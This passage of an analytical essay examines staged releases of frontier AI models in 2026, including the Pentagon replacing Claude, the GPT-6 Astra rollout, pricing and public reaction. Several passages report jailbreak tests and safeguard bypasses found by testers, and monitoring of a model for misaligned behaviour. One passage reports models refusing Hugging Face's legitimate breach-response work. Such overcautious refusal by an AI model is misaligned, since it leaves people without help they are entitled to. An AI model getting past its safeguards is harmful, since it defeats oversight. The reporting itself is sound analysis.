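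Kahn thinks the damage was permanent because customers now know they need a fallback. This is plausible, but a fallback can be as simple as a second account with OpenAI. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies opened one, or how many moved any work to non-American providers.

### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Anthropic's spokesperson in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and until early 2026 it was the only one authorized there. Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted it for any lawful purpose. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled "a whoa moment" for the department's leaders when they realized they might be "so dependent" on one provider with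 no alternative.

Officials knew they couldn't stop using Claude immediately. One told Axios in February that cutting ties would require "an orderly replacement" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). After Anthropic refused the new terms, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products; on March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove them (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations against Iran during the phase-out (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026).

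The 180 days ended on September 2. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved, including all of Palantir's, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. So the department either missed its deadline or granted exceptions. It needed more than six months to make the switch, even with determined leaders and three or four rich companies eager to replace Claude.

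| | Fable 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted access to end | The Commerce Department, for foreign nationals | The customer |
| Notice | Under five hours | Up to 180 days |
| Time customers had to build around it | Three days | Long enough for Palantir to build it into Maven |
| Nearest substitute | Opus 4.8, immediately | Other companies' models, once cleared for classified use |
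| Result | Back after 19 days | About 90 percent replaced after 188 days |

Michael said the users who had moved liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He led the break with Anthropic, so he was unlikely to say they missed Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But this official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, for lacking an API, agents and email access, limits that would have slowed Claude just as much.

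Michael also said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since that model could have fallen behind. He is right, but his point supports using several suppliers more than it supports excluding one. The Pentagon nevertheless affirmed its ban on Mythos on September 3 (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). It is unclear how this affected the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department and was using Mythos in the spring.

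On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. For a soldier in the middle of an operation, a refusal is as bad as an outage, so the judges were also worried about dependency. But having a second model available would reduce that danger whether or not the first one was Claude.

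### OpenAI's agreement with public bodies

While the Pentagon was finishing its move, the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, made it cheaper for other agencies to rely on OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement that cuts the license fee from $15 per user per month to zero and halves usage prices from October 1, 2026 through December 31, 2028. OpenAI has made the same offer to state, local and tribal governments, so about 23 million public employees are eligible. More than a million federal and other government employees already had ChatGPT.

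The agreement has no minimum commitment, so it creates no contractual lock-in, but an agency could still become dependent. For example, a county with 2,000 users whose usage would normally cost $40,000 a month would pay $20,000 a month until the end of 2028. OpenAI hasn't announced a price for 2029. If standard terms return that January, the county would pay $70,000 a month ($40,000 for usage and $30,000 for licenses), three and a half times as much as before. By then it would have had 27 months to build the model into its tax forms and benefit letters, and it may have stopped paying for whatever did the work before.

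The county knows the date, which makes this far less dangerous than what happened on June 12. It can test a second model in 2028 and threaten to leave. But a small county may not have anyone to run that test, and it has little reason to pay for one while usage is cheap. The offer is also valuable. OpenAI reports that Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitize a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes, and it would be a mistake to refuse help like that for two years to avoid a price rise.

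The agreement also approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier for security work, at half price. This provision is the closest to staged access, because a town gets access without competing with other applicants. If the town's security staff come to rely on it, they will depend on OpenAI's policy on refusals as well as its prices.

### Developers depend on their customers and on officials

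Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company quoted by Axios. Before the shutdown three days later, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. Amazon was an early partner and sold Claude through its cloud. A developer gives partners access partly so that they will report faults, but it can't control whom else they tell.

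Anthropic also depends on its outside testers and partners. It needs outsiders to find jailbreaks before criminals do, and a scoring system that its largest partners rejected would have little influence on the next dispute. The company could find other skilled testers, but it has no substitute for the US government, which can stop a release at home and abroad.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about the government's ability to turn off its products. Anthropic also told the courts that the Pentagon's designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. These worries help explain why Anthropic promised officials early access to its models and advance copies of its threat reports. Once agencies plan their work around that early access,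 withdrawing it would hurt them too. For now Anthropic is the more dependent side, because it has no substitute for the US government, while the Pentagon replaced most of its use of Claude within seven months.

### What a customer can control

A customer who doesn't own a model can still control some things around it. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, calls this partial access "bounded sovereignty" and divides it into four layers: data, the model, the infrastructure it runs on, and interactions with it. A payments company using a foreign model through an API usually controls its own data and can record what goes in and out, but it doesn't have the model's weights and can't see how the supplier runs it.

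Lim mainly studies how to stop a model that misbehaves, and tested this on simulated payment disputes with simulated agents. Having complete logs and knowing which version of the model had made a decision made it easier to work out what had gone wrong. A gateway, which is software that every proposed action must pass through, let the company block a bad action before it took effect. Because no real payment system was involved and some results follow directly from how Lim built the simulation, its percentages don't predict what a bank would see.

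The same controls help when access ends, to different degrees:

- Logs give a customer thousands of old requests and approved answers with which to test a replacement.
- A gateway can send requests to another supplier within minutes, provided the customer has already tested one.
- Fixing the version prevents surprises when a developer updates a model, but it can't keep a withdrawn version running. A customer fixed on Fable 5 got the same error message as everyone else.

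Only a copy of the weights would keep the model itself available. For most institutions, keeping an open model in reserve costs less than running everything on one, because the reserve only needs to be good enough for a few weeks.

### How much of it comes from going first

The order of access caused very little of the loss in June. The public all got Fable 5 on one day and all lost it on another, and a company that signed up on June 9 did not become more dependent by signing up before its competitors. The risk in OpenAI's agreement with public bodies comes from the discount and the 27-month period, and would be the same whether governments received the offer first or last.

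The Pentagon is the exception. Going first hurt it because the second supplier took so long to get authorization. Suppose an agency builds 10 workflows a month and needs 5 working days to move each one to another model. If it may use only the first model for a year, it will have 120 workflows to move, which would take 600 working days. If a second model arrives after a month and the agency designs every later workflow to run on both, it will have only 10 to move, which would take 50 days.

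However, an agency that starts a year late and then chooses to use one model for 12 months will have the same 120 workflows. Time spent with a single supplier creates most of the dependency, and early access adds to it only while no comparable model is available. For Glasswing's partners, that period was probably short for everyday programming, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within 16 days, and probably longer for the hardest security work. The partners could report how much of their work now runs only on Mythos, but none seems to have published a figure.

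## Paying customers: expectations, prices and competition

Paying customers usually get a model after the selected partners. Developers tend to start with large companies on contracts, then subscribers on expensive plans, then those on ordinary plans, with free users last or left out. Companies that buy through a cloud provider, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services, have to wait until the provider is ready to sell the model.

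Customers who get a model on the same day may still not be able to use it equally. According to StorageReview, Microsoft lets customers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra either pay for what they use or reserve a guaranteed amount of processing. When demand is high, a bank with reserved processing should get answers at the usual speed, while a bank without it may have to wait. OpenAI also sells guaranteed capacity, which eWeek's *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* describes as surprising because the company has struggled to get enough computing power for its own needs.

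Customers with large contracts don't always get to use a new model earlier. When OpenAI launched Astra, it left the model switched off for companies on its Enterprise plan until their administrators enabled it. An employee at one of these companies might have been able to use Astra on a personal subscription before using it at work.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

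Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the software flaws in that benchmark during training. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI had already held Astra back for several weeks. A spokesperson said that everything had paused after the Hugging Face breach and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). This work included training Astra to refuse more requests. In a test of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work too.

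The delay extended the period when only OpenAI's staff had access to the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says staff got it "weeks before launch," and the company was monitoring Astra's tool use by August 7, which was 27 days before the launch.

| Date in September 2026 | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|
| By September 1 | OpenAI's staff and a small group of testers, including the US government |
| September 3 | Selected organizations in Daybreak |
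| September 4 | The rollout reaches subscribers, including those on the Plus plan |
| By September 7 | All Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, in some parts of ChatGPT, and developers through the API |

Free users and those on the cheapest paid plan did not get access to GPT-6 Astra, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*.

The launch annoyed many subscribers, especially those on Pro, which costs $100 or $200 a month. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that they filled the replies to OpenAI employees' launch posts with complaints. Altman apologized for a "messy" rollout and said he hoped people could use Astra that weekend but couldn't promise it. OpenAI gave paid users one reset of their usage limits for each day they waited, counting from September 3.

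### What subscribers expected, and why

OpenAI kept to its published timetable. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quoted the company on launch day as saying it would start with "a limited set of organizations" and reach all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users "over the coming days." The model reached Plus users the next day.

Pro subscribers were angry because they were used to getting access first. 鲍 writes in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn (*GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车*) that people had long seen Pro users as the first to benefit from new features. OpenAI created that expectation through its earlier launches. It had also said on September 1 that Astra would be available "soon" and that access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would be more limited. A subscriber with no interest in hacking could reasonably conclude that the restriction wouldn't affect them.

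This seems to be an effect of the order, even though the wait was short. If OpenAI had released Astra to everyone on September 4, a Plus subscriber would still have started that day, but would have had no earlier customers to envy. OpenAI also strengthened the expectation by counting its compensation from September 3. Its announcement hadn't promised subscribers access that day, but by compensating them from then, OpenAI treated every later day without access as missed service.

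Plus subscribers had a different and better complaint. They could use Astra in Work, ChatGPT's mode for long tasks, and in Codex, its programming tool, but not in the ordinary chat window. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that only more expensive plans included Astra in chat, with 50 messages a week for $100 a month or 200 a week for $200. In *Clarification Needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a subscriber asked whether this was really the access announced for "all ChatGPT Plus users". The announcement was literally true, but it didn't mention that Plus subscribers couldn't use Astra in ordinary chat, which many readers would have wanted to know.

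Some people in the thread expected Plus to get Astra in chat later because OpenAI had usually started with its expensive plans and then extended access to cheaper ones. OpenAI had not said whether it would do so this time. These subscribers were mistaking an access tier for a stage, since the restriction has no end date or condition for ending it. A company that often extends access this way will encourage that mistake unless it tells customers when it doesn't intend to.

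### The price of Mythos-class access

Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher rate for output tokens, which it writes. The price of Anthropic's strongest class of model fell by 68 percent between April and November 2026:

| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
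|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | The public | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted users | $8 | $40 |

Suppose a security team has a model read 2 million tokens of code and write 200,000 tokens of analysis. The job would have cost $75 at the April price ($50 for input and $25 for output) and $24 at the November price. But Mythos 5.2 is a different model, and if it needed about three times as many tokens for the same job, the team would save nothing.

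The high April price and its later fall are weak evidence that Anthropic was short of chips and that the shortage then eased, though both may be true. In an ordinary market, a seller with too little of something can raise the price until enough buyers give up. Anthropic limited demand by choosing its customers, and then gave them up to $100 million in credits, so the list price didn't have to balance supply and demand. Prices can also fall because a new model is cheaper to run or because a competitor appears. OpenAI priced Astra at $10 and $50 in September, the same as Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

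The stated value of credits can quickly go out of date as prices change. $100 million would have bought 800 billion output tokens from Mythos Preview. The same number from Mythos 5.2 would cost $32 million.

Anthropic also sells a faster version of Mythos 5.2 at double the usual price, $16 and $80, which is still 36 percent below the April price. A company with a severe shortage would probably charge more for speed, although doubling the price is also a way to ration it.

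### Danger, capacity or publicity

People explain restricted launches in three ways, which lead to different predictions: the model is dangerous, the developer has too few chips to serve everyone, or the developer wants the attention that comes from having something others can't buy.

| Explanation | Who should get the model first | What other customers should miss | When the restriction should end |
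|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Defenders and testers | Mainly the dangerous functions | When safeguards work, or attackers have an equal model |
| Too little capacity | The most valuable customers | Heavy use of any kind | When the developer has more chips |
| Publicity | People who will talk about it | The whole model, while hearing a great deal about it | When it stops attracting attention |

Danger best explains the limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to cybersecurity defenders, Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking, and the public got a model of the same class once Anthropic had built safeguards for it. A shortage of chips may also have contributed to the limits in April. AI Directory, summarizing a New York Times report, says some observers think OpenAI could release models faster and to more people because it had more computing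 power than Anthropic.

But a chip shortage can't explain why Mythos 5.2 is still restricted. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model and should need about as many chips per request.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive because it would explain much of the same evidence as danger. Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises it, and the advertisement is better if the warning is true. Critics complained in 2019 that GPT-2 was being withheld for publicity, and that complaint was stronger because the danger was mostly speculative. Independent tests of Mythos Preview did not disappoint, and Anthropic did not lose interest in the restriction once the headlines stopped. Both facts would be surprising if publicity were the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but that doesn't show that it restricted the model to get it.

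The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is the easiest to explain. OpenAI had planned an open launch and restricted the model only because the White House asked. It must therefore have thought it had enough chips. It also complained publicly about the restriction, which it would have welcomed if it had wanted publicity. The explanation is that the government thought the model was dangerous.

Astra's danger explains the weeks of delay and the continuing limits on hacking, but probably not the wait between September 3 and 4. Semafor reported that OpenAI was starting with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, but one day is far too short for that. PHP's developers needed 71 days, from August 11 to October 21, to repair the flaws in PHP, even though the work was their top priority. Defenders benefited more from the looser safeguards they kept after everyone else had Astra than from the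 extra day.

A shortage of chips explains the queue better. A spokesperson cited computing capacity and described Astra as a very large model, according to Notebookcheck. Demand had also grown quickly. Codex had 3 million weekly users in April, up from 2 million less than a month earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to GPT-5 almost at once. Traffic through its API doubled within 48 hours, and Altman told The Verge, "We're out of GPUs," meaning the chips that run the models (Futurism). He also said OpenAI had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day. Even with plenty of chips, a gradual rollout would make sense, because engineers can fix an ordinary software fault before it reaches everyone.

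A model's danger can also cause a shortage of capacity, because safety monitoring uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company uses tools to monitor all of Astra's outside work for signs of misaligned behavior, at "significant compute cost." If this monitoring took a sixth of the available chips, a company that could otherwise serve 6 million people could serve only 5 million. The other million would be waiting because of both the danger and the shortage.

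OpenAI wanted publicity for Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era," as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. But the queue led to complaints and an apology, and OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which is not something a company would normally advertise.

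Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the most ambiguous case. On October 28, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index while only selected users could get it. We would expect this if Google wanted publicity, since it could claim the best model without having to serve many people. Carbon did perform well in Anthropic's own comparison, scoring 53.9 percent on a test of business tasks, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4 percent. But Google could have restricted it for any of the three reasons. A list of the selected users would help show which one applied. Security teams would suggest danger, large cloud customers would suggest a shortage, and a list full of reviewers would suggest publicity.

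A developer can also have a commercial reason to restrict a model, which none of the three explanations covers. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new sales chief. Through Daybreak, OpenAI therefore both decides who can safely have the strongest hacking tools and brings in customers for them. It may judge every application honestly, but it earns money only from the ones it approves.

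### Whether early partners gain over their competitors

Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin, said it was adding Astra to Devin on launch day and had already tested it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the design company Canva also had early access. A competitor that got Astra through the API a few days later could only have started testing it then.

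The value of such a lead depends on how long it lasts and how easily customers can switch. Suppose 2,000 new customers a week choose between two equally good programming agents, and 70 percent of them pick whichever has the newest model. A one-week lead would bring the early company 400 more customers than an even split, while a one-day lead would bring it about 57. Many customers who pay monthly may leave when the other company catches up, but those who sign for a year will stay long after the lead has ended.

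Developers themselves can have a longer lead over the companies that build on their models. OpenAI sells Codex, which competes with Cognition's Devin, and its engineers used Astra to find out why some Codex sessions in a test environment were slow. Their fix cut the delay by a factor of 25 but raised peak memory use by about 30 percent. Cognition could have done similar work with Astra only after OpenAI gave it access. OpenAI's head start probably matters more than the order among outside partners, because its staff get every OpenAI model early.

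Restrictions can also help companies that had no part in the launch. When Hugging Face was responding to the July breach, it tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face told reporters that it had to use an open Chinese model instead. Anthropic lost this work because of its safeguards, and more of its customers could have the same experience in an emergency, when they have no time to apply for looser safeguards.

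### The unpublished framework

The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models gives some developers another advantage. Stan reports that officials previewed it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for its publication and argued that this secrecy entrenches the largest developers.

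Most small developers lose little from the secrecy, because their models are far below the level at which a review would apply. It matters more to a company that expects to reach that level soon. Suppose the company has enough money for six months and plans to launch in five. A 30-day delay for review would leave it with no money on launch day, and any further delay could ruin it. If the company hasn't seen the framework, it may learn of this risk too late to raise more money or arrange early talks with officials.

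The large developers also bear most of the burden, since the framework covers their models. It is therefore unclear whether they gain overall. They do have an advantage in being the only ones who know the rules, which the government could end by publishing those rules.

### Rivals and investors

OpenAI had limited ability to benefit from Fable 5's 19 days offline in June. Its next model was available to only about 20 organizations until after Fable 5 returned, because the government had intervened at OpenAI too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, and Japan's three largest banks became eligible for an advanced Google tool later that month. Companies prepare releases and contracts well in advance, so these dates don't show that Z.ai or Google was responding to the outage. Anthropic's customers could also switch to its Opus 4.8 instead of a rival's model. Daily usage figures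 for each model would be much better evidence of whether rivals gained.

Competitors had less chance to win over subscribers during the Astra launch. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models that same week, so impatient subscribers had alternatives. But most were waiting only a day or a few days, so few would have had a strong reason to leave.

Share prices could help measure what investors think early access is worth. An event study compares a share's movement after an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market's movement that day. If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market and rises 3 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its unexplained gain is 1.8 percent.

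Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when Project Glasswing began, but 10 of its 11 outside partners were public companies or parts of them. On April 7, investors in a security firm such as CrowdStrike learned both that a powerful hacking model existed, which might threaten the firm's business, and that the firm had early access to it. An event study would have to separate the effects of the two, and comparing partners with similar firms outside the program would help. If, after adjusting for market movements, partners' shares fell 2 percent and the others' fell 5 percent, investors might have valued early access at about 3 percent of a partner's market value. But Anthropic chose its partners partly for their importance, so investors might have expected them to cope better with the new model even without early access.

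## Public release, and what staging makes people accept as normal

The general public usually gets a frontier model last. By then people have heard about it for weeks or months, and they may have stopped asking questions that seemed urgent when it was new. Social normalization means that people come to treat something as ordinary and stop questioning it. They can do this without approving of it. Most drivers regard speed cameras as normal, for example, but many still dislike them.

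Staging could normalize three different things:

- powerful capabilities, such as a model that can break into a company network by itself;
- restricted and secret release, in which a company or government decides who gets a model without publishing its reasons;
- official approval before release.

People could get used to one of these and keep objecting to the others.

Worrying less can also be sensible. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors living under surveillance in China, distinguishes two ways of getting used to a danger. In adaptive habituation, people relax because they have learned more about the threat and protect themselves more precisely. In erosive habituation, they relax because nothing bad has visibly happened for a long time. Few people who read about AI face that kind of danger, but the distinction is still useful. A bank has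 adapted to Claude Mythos Preview if it worries less because it has fixed its software, rather than because nothing visibly went wrong over the summer.

### OpenAI's case for gradual exposure

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from each one. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, try it themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low." It also calls for public consultation on major decisions and says the company would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

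The argument holds only if people notice each step, can respond to it, and aren't already committed to the technology when they judge it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts iterative deployment with the company's treatment of GPT-2, which it now regards as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to transform the world in one sudden jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees and argues that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative. He seems right, since OpenAI used the gaps between releases to study the effects.

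Iterative deployment can conflict with staged access. Iterative deployment gives everyone a small increase in capability at a time, while staged access gives a few people the whole increase first. Suppose a developer's best model improves by 10 points a month on some test. If the developer releases each month's version to everyone, the public gets six steps of 10 points in half a year. If only partners get the new versions during that time, the public later gets one step of 60. OpenAI writes that it may make an exception to iterative deployment and limit future models to trusted users if the risks become unacceptable, but those are the models society would have to adapt to most.

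### Whether people notice, and whether they can respond

Many people have little chance to notice a new model. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July and found that 21 percent had not used AI in the past month and another 45 percent had used it a few times at most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the average manager uses AI mostly to search for information and to write better emails and presentations. Such a manager would hardly notice the change from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, because Fable's advantage is greatest on long, complex tasks.

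News coverage doesn't fully make up for this. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, while Fable 5 was offline and the dispute over it was in the news. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 56 percent didn't feel familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety.

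Ordinary users also can't try the abilities that caused the alarm, because Fable 5's safeguards block them. They can test Fable 5 on everyday work such as spreadsheets, but they have to rely on others to learn what harm the underlying model could do to a target such as a power company.

Officials were better placed to respond. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. That was 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a week before Fable 5 came out. The timing is good evidence for part of OpenAI's argument, because the government had time to prepare a policy before the public had a model of that class. It is also evidence that officials can respond to a model that most people have never used.

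### The objection that the public is consulted last

The opposing argument is that each stage makes the next seem already decided. By June 9, when the public could choose whether to buy Fable 5, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for more than three months, about 200 organizations had joined Project Glasswing, and the company had filed confidentially to sell shares. It was late by then to ask whether anyone should sell such a model. RUSI makes a related complaint about "securitisation," which means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. It worries that most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say in who gets frontier models.

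The public had little say, but not because of staging. Nobody would have consulted the public if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on April 7. The restricted stage left 63 days for a consultation, though neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have held one. Staging did change how many organizations had a stake in the model by the time everyone else could try it.

People don't always accept what looks settled. The Annenberg researchers had also surveyed their panel in February and March, before Mythos Preview, and 1,241 people answered both times. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a count of at least 75 data center projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the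 year. Perhaps people resist more where they have a way to do so, since residents can object to a building at a planning meeting but have no such meeting for a model.

### From withheld to public in 63 days

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. On June 9, it began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The capability had not become less dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a recent test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

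Anthropic's explanation is that its safeguards had improved. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The company had already made better safeguards a condition of release in April, so it didn't invent this reason in June. Its launch post gives evidence from two sets of tests. In a set of hacking tests where nobody tried to evade the new filters, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. An outside partner also tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

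The same post disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Amazon's researchers found their narrower bypass within two days of the launch. The safeguards were clearly stronger than before. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have said in April how strong they would need to be, so outsiders had no fixed standard for judging whether they were ready.

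Critics have a different explanation, that the April warning was overstated. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the pattern "scare, hype, release" and traces it to GPT-2, which some of Anthropic's founders worked on at OpenAI. He points out that two months had passed without a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence because few attackers had the model then.

Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) has better evidence, from security professionals interviewed before Fable 5 came out. One researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than they could deal with "for months if not years," and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. But these critics mostly objected to how governments had reacted, and Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance." Reuters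 also mentions that Google had just detected a major crime group that used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale.

Anthropic's written warning was narrower than the public alarm. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview judged catastrophic risks to be low. It expected, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if everyone got the model. Anthropic restricted the model largely because of its hacking ability, though its own safety policy didn't require the restriction. Someone who heard only that the model was "too dangerous to release" could easily have imagined a worse danger.

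The Annenberg surveys offer little support for a third possibility, that people simply stopped being alarmed. The share of adults who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 41.9 to 39.5 percent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4 to 67.9 percent. Both changes are small enough that they could be chance. Neither question mentioned Mythos, so a short-lived scare about that model might not show up in the answers. Officials were still alarmed, since the Commerce Department stopped foreign access to Fable 5 three days after its release.

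Improved safeguards best explain the public release. Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. It would have had much less reason to do so if it had decided that the April warning was wrong, or had just been waiting for people to calm down. The planned share sale may have affected the timing. Anthropic admitted making its safeguards broader than it wanted so that it could release the public model sooner, which suggests it was in a hurry but not that the safeguards were for show.

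### Whether warnings lose force

Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares AI companies' warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf, except that this boy is also trying to sell shares in "Wolf Inc." If warning fatigue set in, people would pay less attention to each new warning or be less likely to believe it.

Attention has not followed that pattern. Jan Leike's public warning about safety when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Jacob Coxon's resignation post from Anthropic that September said much the same thing and passed 100 million views within days, so the earlier drop does not show that people had tired of such warnings.

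Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centers had prepared the audience. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they encounter it, whether or not it is true. Both could explain the size of the response, but neither makes Coxon's warning more accurate than Leike's. View counts are also a poor measure of belief, since people share posts they think are ridiculous.

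Public concern about AI has been steadier than public attention to it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. The flat period could reflect habituation, because models improved enormously while concern stayed the same. It could also mean that the warnings neither persuaded nor tired people very much.

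The average also hides a change among young adults. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Fatigue would predict the opposite, at least for this age group.

Using AI doesn't reliably make people less worried about it either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it more negatively. In the summer Annenberg survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. But people who dislike AI are less likely to use it, so this gap doesn't show that use reduces worry.

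Most experiments have not tested how people react to a new warning after many earlier ones seemed to come to nothing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) instead studied whether dramatic warnings make people care less about present problems. The study included three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, and concern about present harms stayed high.

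Successful staging could make a developer's warnings look false, because a listener who ignores the effect of the restrictions will trust the developer less when they prevent harm. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a developer warns honestly or only for publicity. Each warning has a 30 percent chance of being followed by visible harm if the developer is honest, and a 5 percent chance if it wants publicity. After four warnings with no visible harm, the listener should put the chance that the developer is honest at about 23 percent, or 0.7⁴/(0.7⁴ + 0.95⁴). But if restricting the models cuts the chance of visible harm after an honest warning to 5 percent too, the lack of harm is no evidence either way, and the listener's estimate should stay at 50 percent.

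### Whether an exception becomes the rule

OpenAI wrote in June that the official review process used for the GPT-5.6 preview should not become "the long-term default." It added that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases," which would be a more permanent form of official review.

OpenAI partly got what it wanted, because GPT-6 Astra began reaching subscribers in September, only a day after it went to the first selected organizations. But by then the White House had a standing framework, and the government was among those testing Astra before launch. Official testing had made news in June, but by September it was a routine part of a launch, and subscribers complained mostly about the wait and the usage limits.

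The executive order had already provided for early government access 24 days before the GPT-5.6 preview, so the preview probably wasn't the main precedent for it. But the preview may have shown other developers that OpenAI would go along with a request that had no clear legal force.

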